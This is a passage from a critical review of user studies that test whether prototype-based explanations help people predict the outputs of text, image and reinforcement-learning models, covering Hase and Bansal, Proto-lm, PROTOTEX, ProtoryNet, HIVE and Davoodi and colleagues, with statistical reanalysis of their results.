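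Chance is a bigger worry because there were so many comparisons. The two main results tables contain 20 estimates, covering five methods, two datasets and two tests. If no explanation had any effect, we would still expect about one of the 20 to have a *p* value below .05, and Hase and Bansal found two. The common Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which would lower it to .0025. Even counting only the five counterfactual estimates, the threshold would be .01, and the prototype result (*p* = .032) would not meet it. The correction is strict, particularly when estimates overlap as these do, but it shows that this result needs to be replicated.

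The design also leaves open what caused the improvement. Everyone made the second round of predictions with explanations, on items they had already seen. Some people may have improved just by considering the same question twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations to measure this. On edited inputs, all five methods showed gains, ranging from 2.48 points for Decision Boundary to 9.53 for Prototype. The other four methods averaged about 5 points without Prototype. Each explanation may have helped a little, or part of the gain may have come from the second attempt. The forward test is evidence against a large practice effect, since the average change there was close to zero. But participants in that test could not see the explained examples while answering, so the two rounds may not be comparable.

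A significant gain for prototypes doesn't show that they are better than the other methods. They beat LIME by 4.3 points on edited inputs, but a rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two groups as independent, gives that difference a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The two groups were also predicting different models. LIME and Anchor explained an ordinary network, while the Prototype method replaces its final layer and retrains it. One network's response to an edit may be easier to guess than the other's.

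Participants saw the importance scores together with the prototype, and no group saw either alone. Someone could have ignored the prototype and checked whether the important words were still there after the edit, in which case the list of features would have been useful rather than the example. The similarity score might also have helped, since the predicted class may be easier to change when an input is far from its prototype.

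The Composite condition, which also included prototypes, had the most responses. Its counterfactual gain was 7.36 ± 9.38 points, so there was no clear improvement. This estimate is close to the one for prototypes, so it doesn't contradict the prototype result, but it offers little independent support. It also suggests that adding three more explanations to a prototype has no obvious benefit.

### Two edited reviews

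Hase and Bansal describe one edited review where the explanations seemed to help and one where they did not. The first originally read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Most readers would probably call this negative, but the model's output was positive. The edited version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the output was still positive.

The closest prototype was "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget." The explanation marked "but" and "funny" as the important words. A participant could infer that the model gives a positive output when a sentence complains about a film and then finds something to like in it. The edited sentence follows the same pattern, so the output should stay the same. Among the participants who saw either prototypes or LIME, five out of six predicted the output correctly with the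 explanation, and three out of six did without it.

This is how examples are meant to work. The model's output contradicts the reader's own judgement, and the prototype gives the reader a reason to expect that output again. But the improvement was two answers, shared between two methods. LIME supported the same prediction differently, by listing as positive two words that the edit had not changed, "funny" and "moment". And a participant shown prototypes would have reached the same conclusion by noticing only that "but" and "funny" were still in the sentence.

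The model classified the second review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. After the review was edited to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", the model classified it as negative. Only seven of 13 responses across the methods were correct after the explanations, and accuracy did not improve with any method.

In this case the closest prototype was a review praising a first-time director for coping with the sappier parts of his screenplay. The explanation marked no words as important. A reader might guess that both films are sentimental and well made, but couldn't infer from that which of three replacements would change the output. "Teary" could matter because it is less flattering than "bittersweet", "devoid" could matter because it often appears in negative reviews, or the two might matter only in combination.

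Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones. A factor is sufficient if its presence is enough to produce the output, and necessary if the output would change without it. In the first review, "but" and "funny" may have been sufficient for a positive output, which is useful to know when an edit leaves them in place. To predict when an edit will change the output, a participant needs to know which parts of the input are necessary, or how close the input is to the other class. The explanation shows only the winning prototype, so the participant doesn't learn where the nearest negative one is.

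If this is right, prototypes should help more with edits that leave the output unchanged than with edits that reverse it. Both reviews fit that pattern, but they are only two items, and the paper does not report accuracy separately for each kind of edit.

The edits are also odd. No reviewer would write about "devoid events", and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their edited reviews often don't look like real ones. They kept these reviews because a model will produce some output even for strange inputs, and they wanted to test all of its possible behaviour. A person who edits a review or corrects an income record will usually make more sensible changes, and prototypes might be more or less helpful with those.

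### Whether prototypes help only beside the input

To explain why prototypes helped with edited inputs but not with new ones, Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may be useful only when people see them next to the input. In the counterfactual test, participants could see the original input, its prototype and the edited version together. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, and some said this was difficult.

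Memory is probably part of the reason, but participants in the forward test also see only some of the prototypes. Each example comes with one prototype, so 16 examples can show at most 16 of the review classifier's 80 prototypes, or 16 of the income classifier's 40. A new input may well be closest to a prototype that the participant has never seen. Even if she has seen it, she has to recognise the match herself.

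An edited input differs from the original by a few words or details, and the explanation has already shown the participant which prototype is closest to the original. She only has to judge whether the edit breaks that match, which takes much less work than finding a match among dozens of possibilities.

An experiment could test how much is due to memory by letting people consult the explained examples during the forward test, or by hiding the explanation before people answer in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal did neither. Showing the new input's closest prototype beside it would remove both obstacles in the forward test, but it would also leak the answer, because the model outputs that prototype's class.

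The contrast between the two tests may also be smaller than it looks. The results differ by about 12.2 points, and the published intervals imply an uncertainty of about 12.9 points either way if the two results are again treated as independent. The data therefore suggest a real difference but don't establish one. Although only one result is significant, prototypes may be somewhat useful in both tests or not very useful in either.

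### Why the ratings were no guide

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal told them to judge how well it showed the model's reasons, whether or not the output was correct. The prototypes averaged 4.45 for reviews, about the middle of the five methods, and 4.20 for income records, the lowest of the five. LIME had the highest average on both. Someone choosing the highest-rated method would have picked LIME over the prototypes, the only method with a significant gain on edited inputs.

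In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal checked whether people were more accurate on items whose explanations they rated highly. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. These intervals include zero, but at their upper ends the ratings would be useful, with accuracy roughly 20 points higher for an explanation rated 6 than for one rated 2. Hase and Bansal accordingly say they have not shown that there is no association. In the slides for his thesis defence, Hase goes further and concludes that users can't tell whether explanations are good, which these intervals don't support.

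The analysis also combined all five methods, so it does not show whether people could tell a helpful prototype from an unhelpful one. This matters because, on reviews, people's ratings of prototypes varied more than their ratings of any other method.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the prototype result as of October 2026. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared a simulated agent with Hase and Bansal's human participants, but only on forward simulation, where prototypes had not helped. Most later work on counterfactual simulation studies language models that explain their answers in words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tests such explanations with both people and language models as predictors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares a model's own rationales with feature scores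 put into words.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) has annotators first decide whether an explanation implies any output for the altered input. If it doesn't, the item counts as unsimulatable and is left out of the measure of precision. This rule would matter for prototypes. For the bittersweet film, a prototype with no important words implies very little about the edited sentence, so annotators might well have excluded it. Hase and Bansal required an answer, so their accuracy figure doesn't distinguish explanations that misled people from those that left them guessing. A misleading prototype needs replacing, whereas an uninformative one might only need a second example from the other class.

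*Proto-lm* (2023) measured how often people who saw prototypes could reproduce a language model's outputs, but it did not ask them about altered inputs.

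## Predicting a model while its prototypes are in view

Hase and Bansal hid the explanations while people predicted outputs for new inputs, so participants had to rely on memory. Other researchers have left the prototypes on screen. This makes the task easier, but participants may then read the model's output off the display (answer leakage) instead of working it out. *ConSim* withholds explanations during its test phase for this reason. When a study shows explanations during testing, the meaning of a high score depends on how much the display reveals about the output and what the comparison group saw.

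### Examples with their labels attached

The highest scores come from *Proto-lm*, which adds a layer of prototypes to a language model that classifies text. Each prototype belongs to one class, and people see it as the closest training text from that class. The researchers tested the method on two tasks: sorting snippets of film reviews into positive and negative, and deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and had three workers judge each of 50 examples per task. There were four conditions:

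- the text alone
- the text with randomly chosen prototypes
- the text with the five prototypes most similar to it
- the text with those five prototypes and the model's output

With the five most similar prototypes, workers matched 90.0% of the model's outputs on reviews and 92.0% on questions. With random prototypes, they matched 42.3% and 48.7%.

The sample questionnaire makes the first pair of scores less impressive. It shows a review that reads "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002" above five matched reviews, such as "utterly absorbing". Each of the five is followed by a line saying that its sentiment was positive. The worker then has to say whether the model's decision was positive or negative, and can copy the label that appears five times. In the model's calculation, each prototype counts towards the class it is labelled with, so the labels of the closest prototypes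 will usually match the output, and a worker could probably get nearly everything right without reading the reviews.

Testing a group that saw only the five labels would show how much of the score comes from copying. Poché and colleagues use a similar baseline, leaked class names.

The same flaw is clearest in the fourth condition, where workers can see the model's output. A worker who copies that output will match the model every time, so her fidelity can't show whether she understands how the model works. Workers' answers also matched the true labels slightly less often when the output was on screen than when they saw prototypes alone. The researchers think workers were repeating the model's mistakes, which would be a sign that they were accepting its output rather than predicting it.

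Workers could also do well by ignoring the prototypes and classifying the text themselves. The researchers used the best versions of the model in this test, which were right on 97.0% of reviews and 94.6% of questions. If the 50 examples were typical, a worker who always gave the true label would have scored about the same, which is higher than workers scored with prototypes. A typical set of 50 reviews would include only one or two of the model's errors, so almost nothing in the test required knowledge of the model.

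### From a learned prototype to five sentences

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOTEX*, tested people on a much less accurate selection of outputs. Their classifier decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. It turns the sentence into a latent vector and compares this with 20 prototype tensors, which are arrays of numbers in the same latent space. These arrays are not sentences, so training has to tie them to real examples. It does this partly by reducing two quantities:

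L₁ = the average, over all prototypes, of the squared distance to the nearest training sentence

L₂ = the average, over all training sentences, of the squared distance to the nearest prototype

Reducing L₁ keeps every prototype close to at least one training sentence, and reducing L₂ spreads the prototypes out so that every training sentence has one nearby. Suppose the latent space is a line with training sentences at 0, 1 and 4 and prototypes at 0 and 5. L₁ is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, and L₂ is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Moving the second prototype from 5 to 4 puts it on a sentence, which lowers L₁ to 0 and L₂ to 0.33.

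The classifier produces an output by weighing the input's distances to all the prototypes. It explains the output by displaying the training sentence closest to each of the five prototypes that influenced it most. Das and colleagues also had to stop the prototypes from clustering around the same few sentences. The five sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes would total 100 without repeats. Only 17 were distinct at first, but 88 were after the researchers normalised the distances.

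Nineteen of the prototypes represent propaganda and one represents its absence. If the five on display are all different, at least four of them represent propaganda, whatever the model's output. Participants therefore can't get the answer by counting examples from each class, as they can with *Proto-lm*, but the display may also be less informative.

### Fifty per cent correct

Das and colleagues tested people on 20 sentences, five each of propaganda the model had detected, propaganda it had missed, harmless sentences it had classified correctly and harmless sentences it had flagged. They told participants that the model was wrong half the time. One condition showed the model's five examples and the other showed five random training sentences. Participants predicted the model's decision by choosing "definitely", "probably", "probably not", "definitely not" or "I have no idea".

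| Result | Model's examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 50% | 43.3% |
| Unable to predict | 8% | 23.3% |

Das and colleagues conclude that their examples help people predict the model. They collected 540 responses across this task and another one, but don't report how many people took part. This exceeds the 70 they consider necessary for comparing groups, though a large sample doesn't guarantee that a particular difference is reliable.

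The percentages are consistent with 60 answers in each condition, 30 of them correct with the model's examples and 26 with the random ones. If so, the difference of 6.7 points has a margin of error of about 18 points. Even if all 540 responses had come from this task, the margin would be about 8 points, which is still larger than the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model's examples improved people's predictions.

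The difference in "no idea" answers is more likely to be real. On the same assumption, people gave 14 such answers out of 60 with random examples and 5 out of 60 with the model's examples. Among the remaining answers, 26 out of 46 (57%) were correct with random examples and 30 out of 55 (55%) with the model's. The model's examples seem to have made people more willing to guess, but their guesses were no better.

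When shown the model's examples, people predicted 57% of its correct outputs and 43% of its errors. Belief projection would produce almost the same figures. In the other task, people judged for themselves whether a sentence was propaganda, and without any examples they were right 59% of the time. If they were just as accurate on the sentences the model got wrong as on those it got right, and assumed that the model agreed with them, they would predict 59% of its correct outputs and 41% of its errors. The gap between 57% and 43% is also small enough to be due to chance. These results are therefore not evidence that the examples taught people where the model goes wrong.

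### How the baseline changes the gain

The same score can look like a large gain or no gain at all, depending on the comparison.

| Score with prototypes | Comparison | Comparison score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, propaganda (Das and colleagues) | Picking one of the five answers at random | 40% | +10 |
| | Random training examples | 43.3% | +6.7 |
| | Tossing a coin between the two outputs | 50% | 0 |
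| 90.0%, film reviews (*Proto-lm*) | Random prototypes | 42.3% | +47.7 |
| | LIME | 87.3% | +2.7 |
| | Always giving the true label | About 97% | About −7 |
| 92.0%, questions (*Proto-lm*) | Random prototypes | 48.7% | +43.3 |
| | LIME | 90.3% | +1.7 |
| | Always giving the true label | About 95% | About −3 |

Das and colleagues put random guessing at 40%, because two of the five answers count as correct for any sentence. But this assumes that people who guess choose "I have no idea" a fifth of the time. Someone who always guesses among the other four answers has a 50% chance of being right, which is what people scored with the model's examples.

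Random examples give both groups the same amount to read, but they can make people less accurate if people assume they are relevant. When Das and colleagues asked people to recognise propaganda for themselves, accuracy fell from 59% with no examples to 44% with random ones. On a set where half of the model's outputs were wrong, people did better with the model's examples than with random ones but worse than with none, so a comparison with random examples alone would have made the model's examples look helpful.

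Something similar probably happened with *Proto-lm*. Most people can tell whether a film review is positive, and the model is right 97% of the time, so workers who relied on their own judgement should have matched it on most reviews. With random prototypes they matched it on only 42.3%, which is worse than guessing. The sample questionnaire falsely describes the random prototypes as reviews that the model considers similar, and labels two of them positive and three negative. Workers who trusted those labels would have had good reason to abandon a correct answer. Much of the 47.7-point gap may therefore be due to the random prototypes misleading workers.

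Scores were closer between prototypes and other explanation methods. Besides LIME, the researchers tested Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, which trace an output back through the network to the words that affected it. Workers scored 84.7% on reviews and 84.3% on questions with Integrated Gradients, and 78.0% and 88.0% with Guided Backprop. Prototypes had the highest score on both tasks, but led LIME by only 2.7 points on reviews and 1.7 on questions. If each score rests on 150 answers, the margin of error on these differences is about 7 points, so the data don't show whether prototypes help more than LIME. The lead over Guided Backprop on reviews is unlikely to be due to chance.

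Workers shown prototypes also appear to have answered a different question from workers shown the other three methods. In the sample questionnaire for prototypes, workers have to give the model's decision, whereas in the one for the other methods they have to give the sentiment of the review, with positive words highlighted in green and negative words in red. The model is so accurate that the two questions usually have the same answer. But a worker who disagreed with the highlighting had no reason to report the model's decision, so her answer would count as a failed prediction even though she was asked only about the review.

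Two recent studies of language models, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, handle the baseline more carefully by comparing predictions made before and after the explanation. Neither tests training examples, but one result is relevant to how to display them. When *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* turned feature scores into text, predictions improved most when a fixed template quoted the most important sentence of the source. They improved very little when a language model rewrote the evidence as fluent prose.

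### Matching sentences to prototypes

To predict a model's output from prototypes, a person has to see which prototypes an input resembles and then work out what the model does with them. In *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) tested the first step. Their model, ProtoryNet, splits a review into sentences and matches each one to a single prototype sentence. A recurrent network, which processes items in order, then turns the sequence of matches into a positive or negative output. For restaurant reviews, the model needs only 15 prototypes, ranging from "I love this place" to "Food was terrible".

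The researchers recruited 111 people, 42 of whom had no technical background. Participants saw a sentence and chose the most suitable prototype from four options: the one the model had matched to the sentence, two random prototypes and "None of the above". They chose the model's match more often for ProtoryNet than for ProSeNet, an earlier system whose prototypes are whole texts. The difference was significant for both technical and non-technical participants. Participants also rated the choice as easier with ProtoryNet.

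This suggests that shorter prototypes are easier to relate to an input. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) goes further and matches prototypes to spans of text within a sentence. Showing people those spans could address a problem with the propaganda examples, where people see whole sentences and have to guess which phrase matters. However, the matching test was fairly easy because participants could often rule out the wrong options. For example, a random prototype about soggy fries is a poor match for a sentence about a rude waiter. The model has to choose among all its prototypes, some of which are close in meaning.

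Even someone who matched every sentence correctly might not be able to predict the output. Each prototype has a sentiment score, and the obvious strategy is to average the scores across a review. When Hong and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with this average, it classified 80.2% of restaurant reviews correctly, compared with 96.2% for the full model. The two methods must therefore disagree on at least 16% of those reviews. For film reviews the figures were 60.2% and 91.4%, so they must disagree on at least 31%. People would also need to know how the network uses the order of the sentences, which the matching test didn't measure.

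In another test, participants saw three reviews that the model had misclassified and had to identify which prototype caused each error. One three-sentence review warned people to avoid a garage that had charged $800 and left the car with more problems than before, but the model classified it as positive. Participants saw the model's output, the true sentiment, and the prototype for each sentence with its sentiment score. The scores were 0.005, 0.198 and 0.683, where 1 is most positive. Because the model had wrongly classified the review as positive, participants could pick the prototype with the highest score without reading any of the prototypes.

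Participants were better at identifying which prototype caused an error with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet, although the difference was not significant for non-technical people. But participants already knew about the error, so they didn't have to anticipate it. The researchers also decided among themselves which prototype had caused it. They could have tested their decision by replacing that prototype and checking whether the model's output changed.

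### Anticipating a driving agent's failures

Prototypes can also explain agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced a network that wraps around a trained agent and selects actions by comparing the current situation with prototypes. The paper reported that the network gave people better-calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanations or none. People had to choose these prototypes by hand, so *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) introduced a way to select them automatically. The method sorts recorded situations into groups by the agent's main action, such as braking or steering left, and picks one real situation to represent each group.

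They tested the result on a simulated racing car with two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototype images. The other saw a written notice saying that the car had learned from millions of simulations to complete the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available. Everyone looked at the same 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the familiar track, where the car had driven safely, and ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, where it had failed.

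Both groups gave similar ratings on familiar scenes. On unfamiliar ones, people who saw prototypes gave ratings closer to the true outcome, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures, but they report no significance test for this result.

Answer leakage is less of a concern here than with *Proto-lm*, because the prototypes explained the agent in general and did not reveal the outcome of a particular scene. But the car drove safely in every familiar scene and failed in every unfamiliar one. A participant could get full marks by calling any strange-looking scene unsafe, and pictures of the ordinary track would make strange scenes easier to spot. This is a sensible rule of thumb, since models often fail in unfamiliar conditions. A test of whether people understood more than that would also need unfamiliar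 roads that the car can handle and familiar ones where it crashes.

The notice may also explain part of the difference, since hearing about millions of simulations could make one group more confident in the car. A third group given random images from the familiar track would help show whether the choice of prototypes mattered.

Participants also had to predict only whether the car would drive safely. Each prototype illustrates an action, so asking them whether the car would accelerate, brake or turn in a given scene would be a more direct test. Participants did rate how well each prototype represented its action, and slightly preferred hand-picked prototypes for every action except accelerating, but those ratings don't measure whether people could predict the car's actions.

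## Image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with prototypes

The racing-car prototypes were whole scenes, and people had to guess which part of a scene mattered. Part-prototype networks remove some of this guesswork by marking a region of the input and the patch of a training picture that it matched. A person who can see why the two match may be able to work out the network's output. Two research groups have tested this with ProtoPNet, the first network of this kind. Participants chose the right class 54.5% of the time in one study and 96.01% in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two studies showed participants.

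### From regions of a picture to a class

Researchers usually test these networks on a collection of bird photographs that covers 200 species, with about 60 pictures of each. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, trained a ProtoPNet on these photographs, following the settings of Chen and colleagues. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

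1. A neural network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 positions holds a latent vector of 128 numbers that describes one region.
2. The model compares the grid with 2,000 prototypes, 10 for each species, which are also vectors of 128 numbers. For each prototype it finds the region with the smallest squared distance, *d*.
3. It turns this distance into a similarity, log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε)). The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.
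4. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total is the output.

Training also replaces each prototype with the latent vector of the nearest region in a training photograph of its species. The model can therefore display that region beside the matching part of the picture it is classifying.

In this invented example there are only two species with two prototypes each. All the weights are 1, and ε is 0.0001.

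| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Total for the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pelican, beak | 0.10 | 2.40 | |
| White pelican, neck | 1.00 | 0.69 | 3.09 |
| Western grebe, head | 0.25 | 1.61 | |
| Western grebe, neck | 0.25 | 1.61 | 3.22 |

The output is "western grebe", although the closest match is with the pelican's beak. Hase and Bansal's classifier uses only the closest prototype, so its output would have been the pelican. ProtoPNet's output would also change if the beak prototype had a weight of 1.2, because the pelican's total would rise to 3.57. So to predict ProtoPNet's output, a person has to judge how strong every match is and know how much each one counts.

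### A decision tree and a shared pool

ProtoTree uses its prototypes one at a time, at the branching points of a decision tree. At each point, the model finds the region of the photograph most similar to the prototype. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the model treats the prototype as present and takes one branch. Otherwise it takes the other. The path ends at a predicted species. The tree that researchers have tested on people has 511 branching points, and a photograph passes through up to 10 of them.

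A decision tree of prototypes needs far fewer of them than ProtoPNet, but it is harder for a person to follow. She has to judge whether each match clears a threshold she can't see, and one mistake puts her on the wrong branch. The prototypes also don't belong to particular species. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) found that the first few prototypes on a path often had little to do with the bird in the photograph.

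ProtoPool reduces the number of prototypes by letting classes share them. Its bird classifier has 202 prototypes for 200 species, and each can count towards several species.

### Choosing among four explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) were the first to test ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on people. (The lead author is Sunnie Kim, not the Kim of the recipe experiment.) They recruited 50 online workers for each study and used the bird photographs because few people can tell 200 species apart. They also hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

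In the main task, participants saw a photograph with explanations for four species and chose the explanation for the correct species. For ProtoPNet, each explanation consisted of prototypes and the regions they matched. Kim and colleagues left out most of the technical detail, including the similarity scores, because people in pilot studies found the full explanation too complex. Participants were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The spread between participants implies a margin of error of about eight points, so the matched regions clearly gave them some help.

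For ProtoTree, participants saw the model's path up to the last two decisions and then made those two themselves by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. Their answers led to one of four species, and they reached the correct one 33.8% of the time. People who agreed with the model on 58% of single decisions would get about this score, since 0.58 × 0.58 is 0.34, and tossing a coin would give 50% agreement. At 58% agreement, a person who made all ten decisions would reach the same species as the model less than 1% of the time. Participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree, so the low score was not due to difficulty understanding how decision trees work.

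The ProtoTree task in particular comes close to forward simulation, because participants carried out two of the model's own steps. But Kim and colleagues asked for the correct species, which was always the model's output too because the networks had classified all of these photographs correctly. In a separate task, people chose the class they thought the model had predicted, but this was run only on two heatmap methods, not on ProtoPNet or ProtoTree. With one of the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM, people who saw misclassified birds identified the correct species 26.4% of the time and the model's output 53.6% of the time. Success at one task is therefore a poor guide to success at the other when the model is wrong.

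HIVE also showed participants a single output with its explanation and asked whether they thought the output was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct outputs and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations hardly helped people tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong outputs to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one has already been told. The study doesn't show how much of this acceptance the prototypes caused, because no group judged the outputs without explanations. People who saw neither names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging them.

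Across all the studies, which included the heatmap methods, participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate, or 10.9 points in high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Whether people see the same similarity

Participants in HIVE also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it had matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. This helps explain why people did so badly on the last two decisions. They can't tell which prototypes the model will treat as present if they can't see what it counts as similar.

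ProtoPNet's similarity scores aren't comparable between photographs, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings instead. They found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, and they treat a negative value as agreement, presumably because the best match has rank 1. Neither correlation was statistically significant (*p* = 0.49 and 0.12). Those *p* values match a sample of ten data points, perhaps one for each of the ten prototypes, which could be too few to detect even a fairly strong relationship. The results are therefore weak evidence, compatible with moderate agreement as well as with none.

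### Naming the class from numbered prototypes

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked people to predict a model's output. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and three other part-prototype networks on images of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves.

2,000 prototypes are too many for a person to look through, so the researchers showed only the ten most similar to the photograph. Those ten don't always determine the output, so the researchers ran each network again with only the top ten and discarded any photograph whose output changed. Most of ProtoPNet's outputs on birds stayed the same, but only 12% of ProtoPool's did. Even with 100 prototypes, only 39% of ProtoPool's outputs stayed the same. The results for ProtoPool therefore cover only the small minority of its outputs that stayed the same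 with ten prototypes.

Participants saw the ten prototypes in order, each with the matching region, a class number and a "relative confidence". This was the prototype's similarity as a percentage of the top prototype's, so similarities of 4, 3 and 2 would appear as 100%, 75% and 50%. Class numbers replaced names such as "white pelican" so that people couldn't use what they knew about birds or cars. ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes, so each was shown with the numbers of its top three classes.

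Participants then gave the number of the class they thought the model had chosen. They were right for 96.01% of ProtoPNet's outputs and between 85% and 93% of those from the other three networks whose prototypes each belong to a single class. They were right for 48.77% of ProtoPool's outputs.

In another experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed people two pairs of pictures at a time, each made up of a prototype and the region it had matched. People could say that one pair, both or neither showed similar things. They judged 40.41% of ProtoPNet's pairs to be similar, and no network scored higher than 42.98%. These figures may be slightly low, because some people may have picked the better of two acceptable pairs instead of choosing "both". But the results imply that people chose "neither" much more often than "both", so many of the matches must have looked wrong.

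The table brings together the results for the three networks. A dash means that the researchers did not run that test.

| What people did | Study | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | ProtoPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct species from four explanations | Kim and colleagues | 54.5% | 33.8% | – |
| Accepted wrong outputs | Kim and colleagues | 53.6% | 62.8% | – |
| Named the model's class from numbered prototypes | Davoodi and colleagues | 96.01% | – | 48.77% |
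| Judged prototype and region similar | Davoodi and colleagues | 40.41% | 34.97% | 31.71% |
| Judged the prototype itself a good patch | Davoodi and colleagues | 65.50% | 89.56% | 61.11% |

ProtoTree's prototypes were among the clearest when people saw them alone, but people rarely thought they resembled the image regions the model matched them to. A clear prototype is not much use if the model matches it to something different, such as a wing to a foot.

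### Counting labels instead of comparing pictures

People could predict 96% of ProtoPNet's outputs even though they didn't think most of its matches looked similar. The simplest explanation is that they counted the class numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that six of the ten prototypes have class number 17, with confidences that add up to 470%, and four have class number 42, with confidences that add up to 290%. A participant can answer 17 without looking at the pictures. The instructions encouraged this by advising participants to look at the class numbers and telling them that the AI chooses according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes are.

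The filter makes counting even more reliable. It keeps only photographs for which the ten prototypes are enough to produce the output, so adding up the confidences for each number nearly repeats the model's final step, except that it leaves out the learned weights.

If people were counting, their accuracy should drop sharply when the class numbers are ambiguous. It fell by almost half with ProtoPool, where each prototype came with three class numbers. People judged ProtoPool's pairs similar only about nine percentage points less often than ProtoPNet's, which seems too small a difference to explain the drop. Davoodi and colleagues attribute the drop partly to prototypes that belong to several classes.

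A little evidence, however, suggests that looking at the pictures may have helped when the count was close. Among the four networks with one class per prototype, ProtoPNet and TesNet had the highest prediction scores and were also the two whose matches people most often judged similar. But four networks are too few to establish a pattern, and they may differ in how evenly the class numbers divide.

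Counting therefore explains the results best, but the experiment can't confirm this because it had no group that saw the numbers and confidences without pictures. If such a group also scored about 96%, the prototypes would have contributed nothing. Davoodi and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so it may be possible to check how often participants' answers matched a simple count.

Davoodi and colleagues defend their test by arguing that someone who understands a decision process should be able to predict its result from the same information. ProtoPNet does reach its output by adding up similarities, and participants showed that they could follow this step. Identifying the classes by number also ruled out belief projection, since even an expert birdwatcher could not match her own identification to a number. But this skill doesn't help people predict the output for a new photograph,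 because only the network can produce the list of prototypes and confidences. As with *Proto-lm*, a high score here mostly reflects answer leakage.

### The case against HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues designed their experiments partly in response to what they saw as flaws in HIVE. As they point out, HIVE tested only two part-prototype networks on one set of photographs, so its scores may not carry over to other networks or to more familiar objects.

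They also distrust fine-grained ratings, because people differ in what they mean by each point on a scale. This could lower the correlation between the similarity ratings and the model's scores. It does not affect the 54.5% and 33.8%, which come from choices. When Davoodi and colleagues replaced the ratings with simpler choices, they also found that people often saw no similarity where the networks had computed it.

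Critics also object that the yellow rectangles ProtoPNet uses to mark regions can include parts of the picture that had little to do with the match, so Davoodi and colleagues outlined only the areas with the strongest response. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) describes training data in which some horse photographs carried a photographer's watermark. ProtoPNet's display highlighted a corner that contained both grass and the watermark, and a more precise method showed that the watermark had driven the match. A person who saw only the highlighted corner couldn't predict whether cropping out the text would change the output. But people still judged most matches dissimilar when they saw Davoodi and colleagues' tighter outlines, so the rectangles can't be the only reason for the mismatch.

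Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE scored participants against the true species, although the participants probably knew little about birds. Kim and colleagues wanted such participants, so that only the explanations could help them. The objection is stronger for the acceptance task. Without species names or knowledge of birds, participants could judge only how well the patches matched, and a network can find good matches for the wrong species.

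Their best point is that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, whereas the model weighs all the prototypes together. In the pelican example, people who saw only the pictures might well choose the pelican, because its beak is the closest match, and could not know that the grebe's total was higher. HIVE may therefore underestimate what people could do with the full explanation. But people who have the scores and the class of every prototype can add up the scores without looking at the pictures. HIVE mainly tested whether people could see the similarity, while Davoodi and colleagues mainly tested whether they could combine scores they had been given.

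Neither group combined the two in a counterfactual test. Researchers could do so by showing participants the full explanation for one photograph and then asking what the model would output if, say, the beak changed colour. Participants would have to work out which matches the change affects.

In HIVE, Kim and colleagues showed that people understand a simple decision tree, but the same participants were barely better than chance at working out ProtoTree's actual decisions. Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of their prediction test, partly because they took HIVE to have shown that people can interpret ProtoTree's tree structure.

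### Why a close match can look wrong

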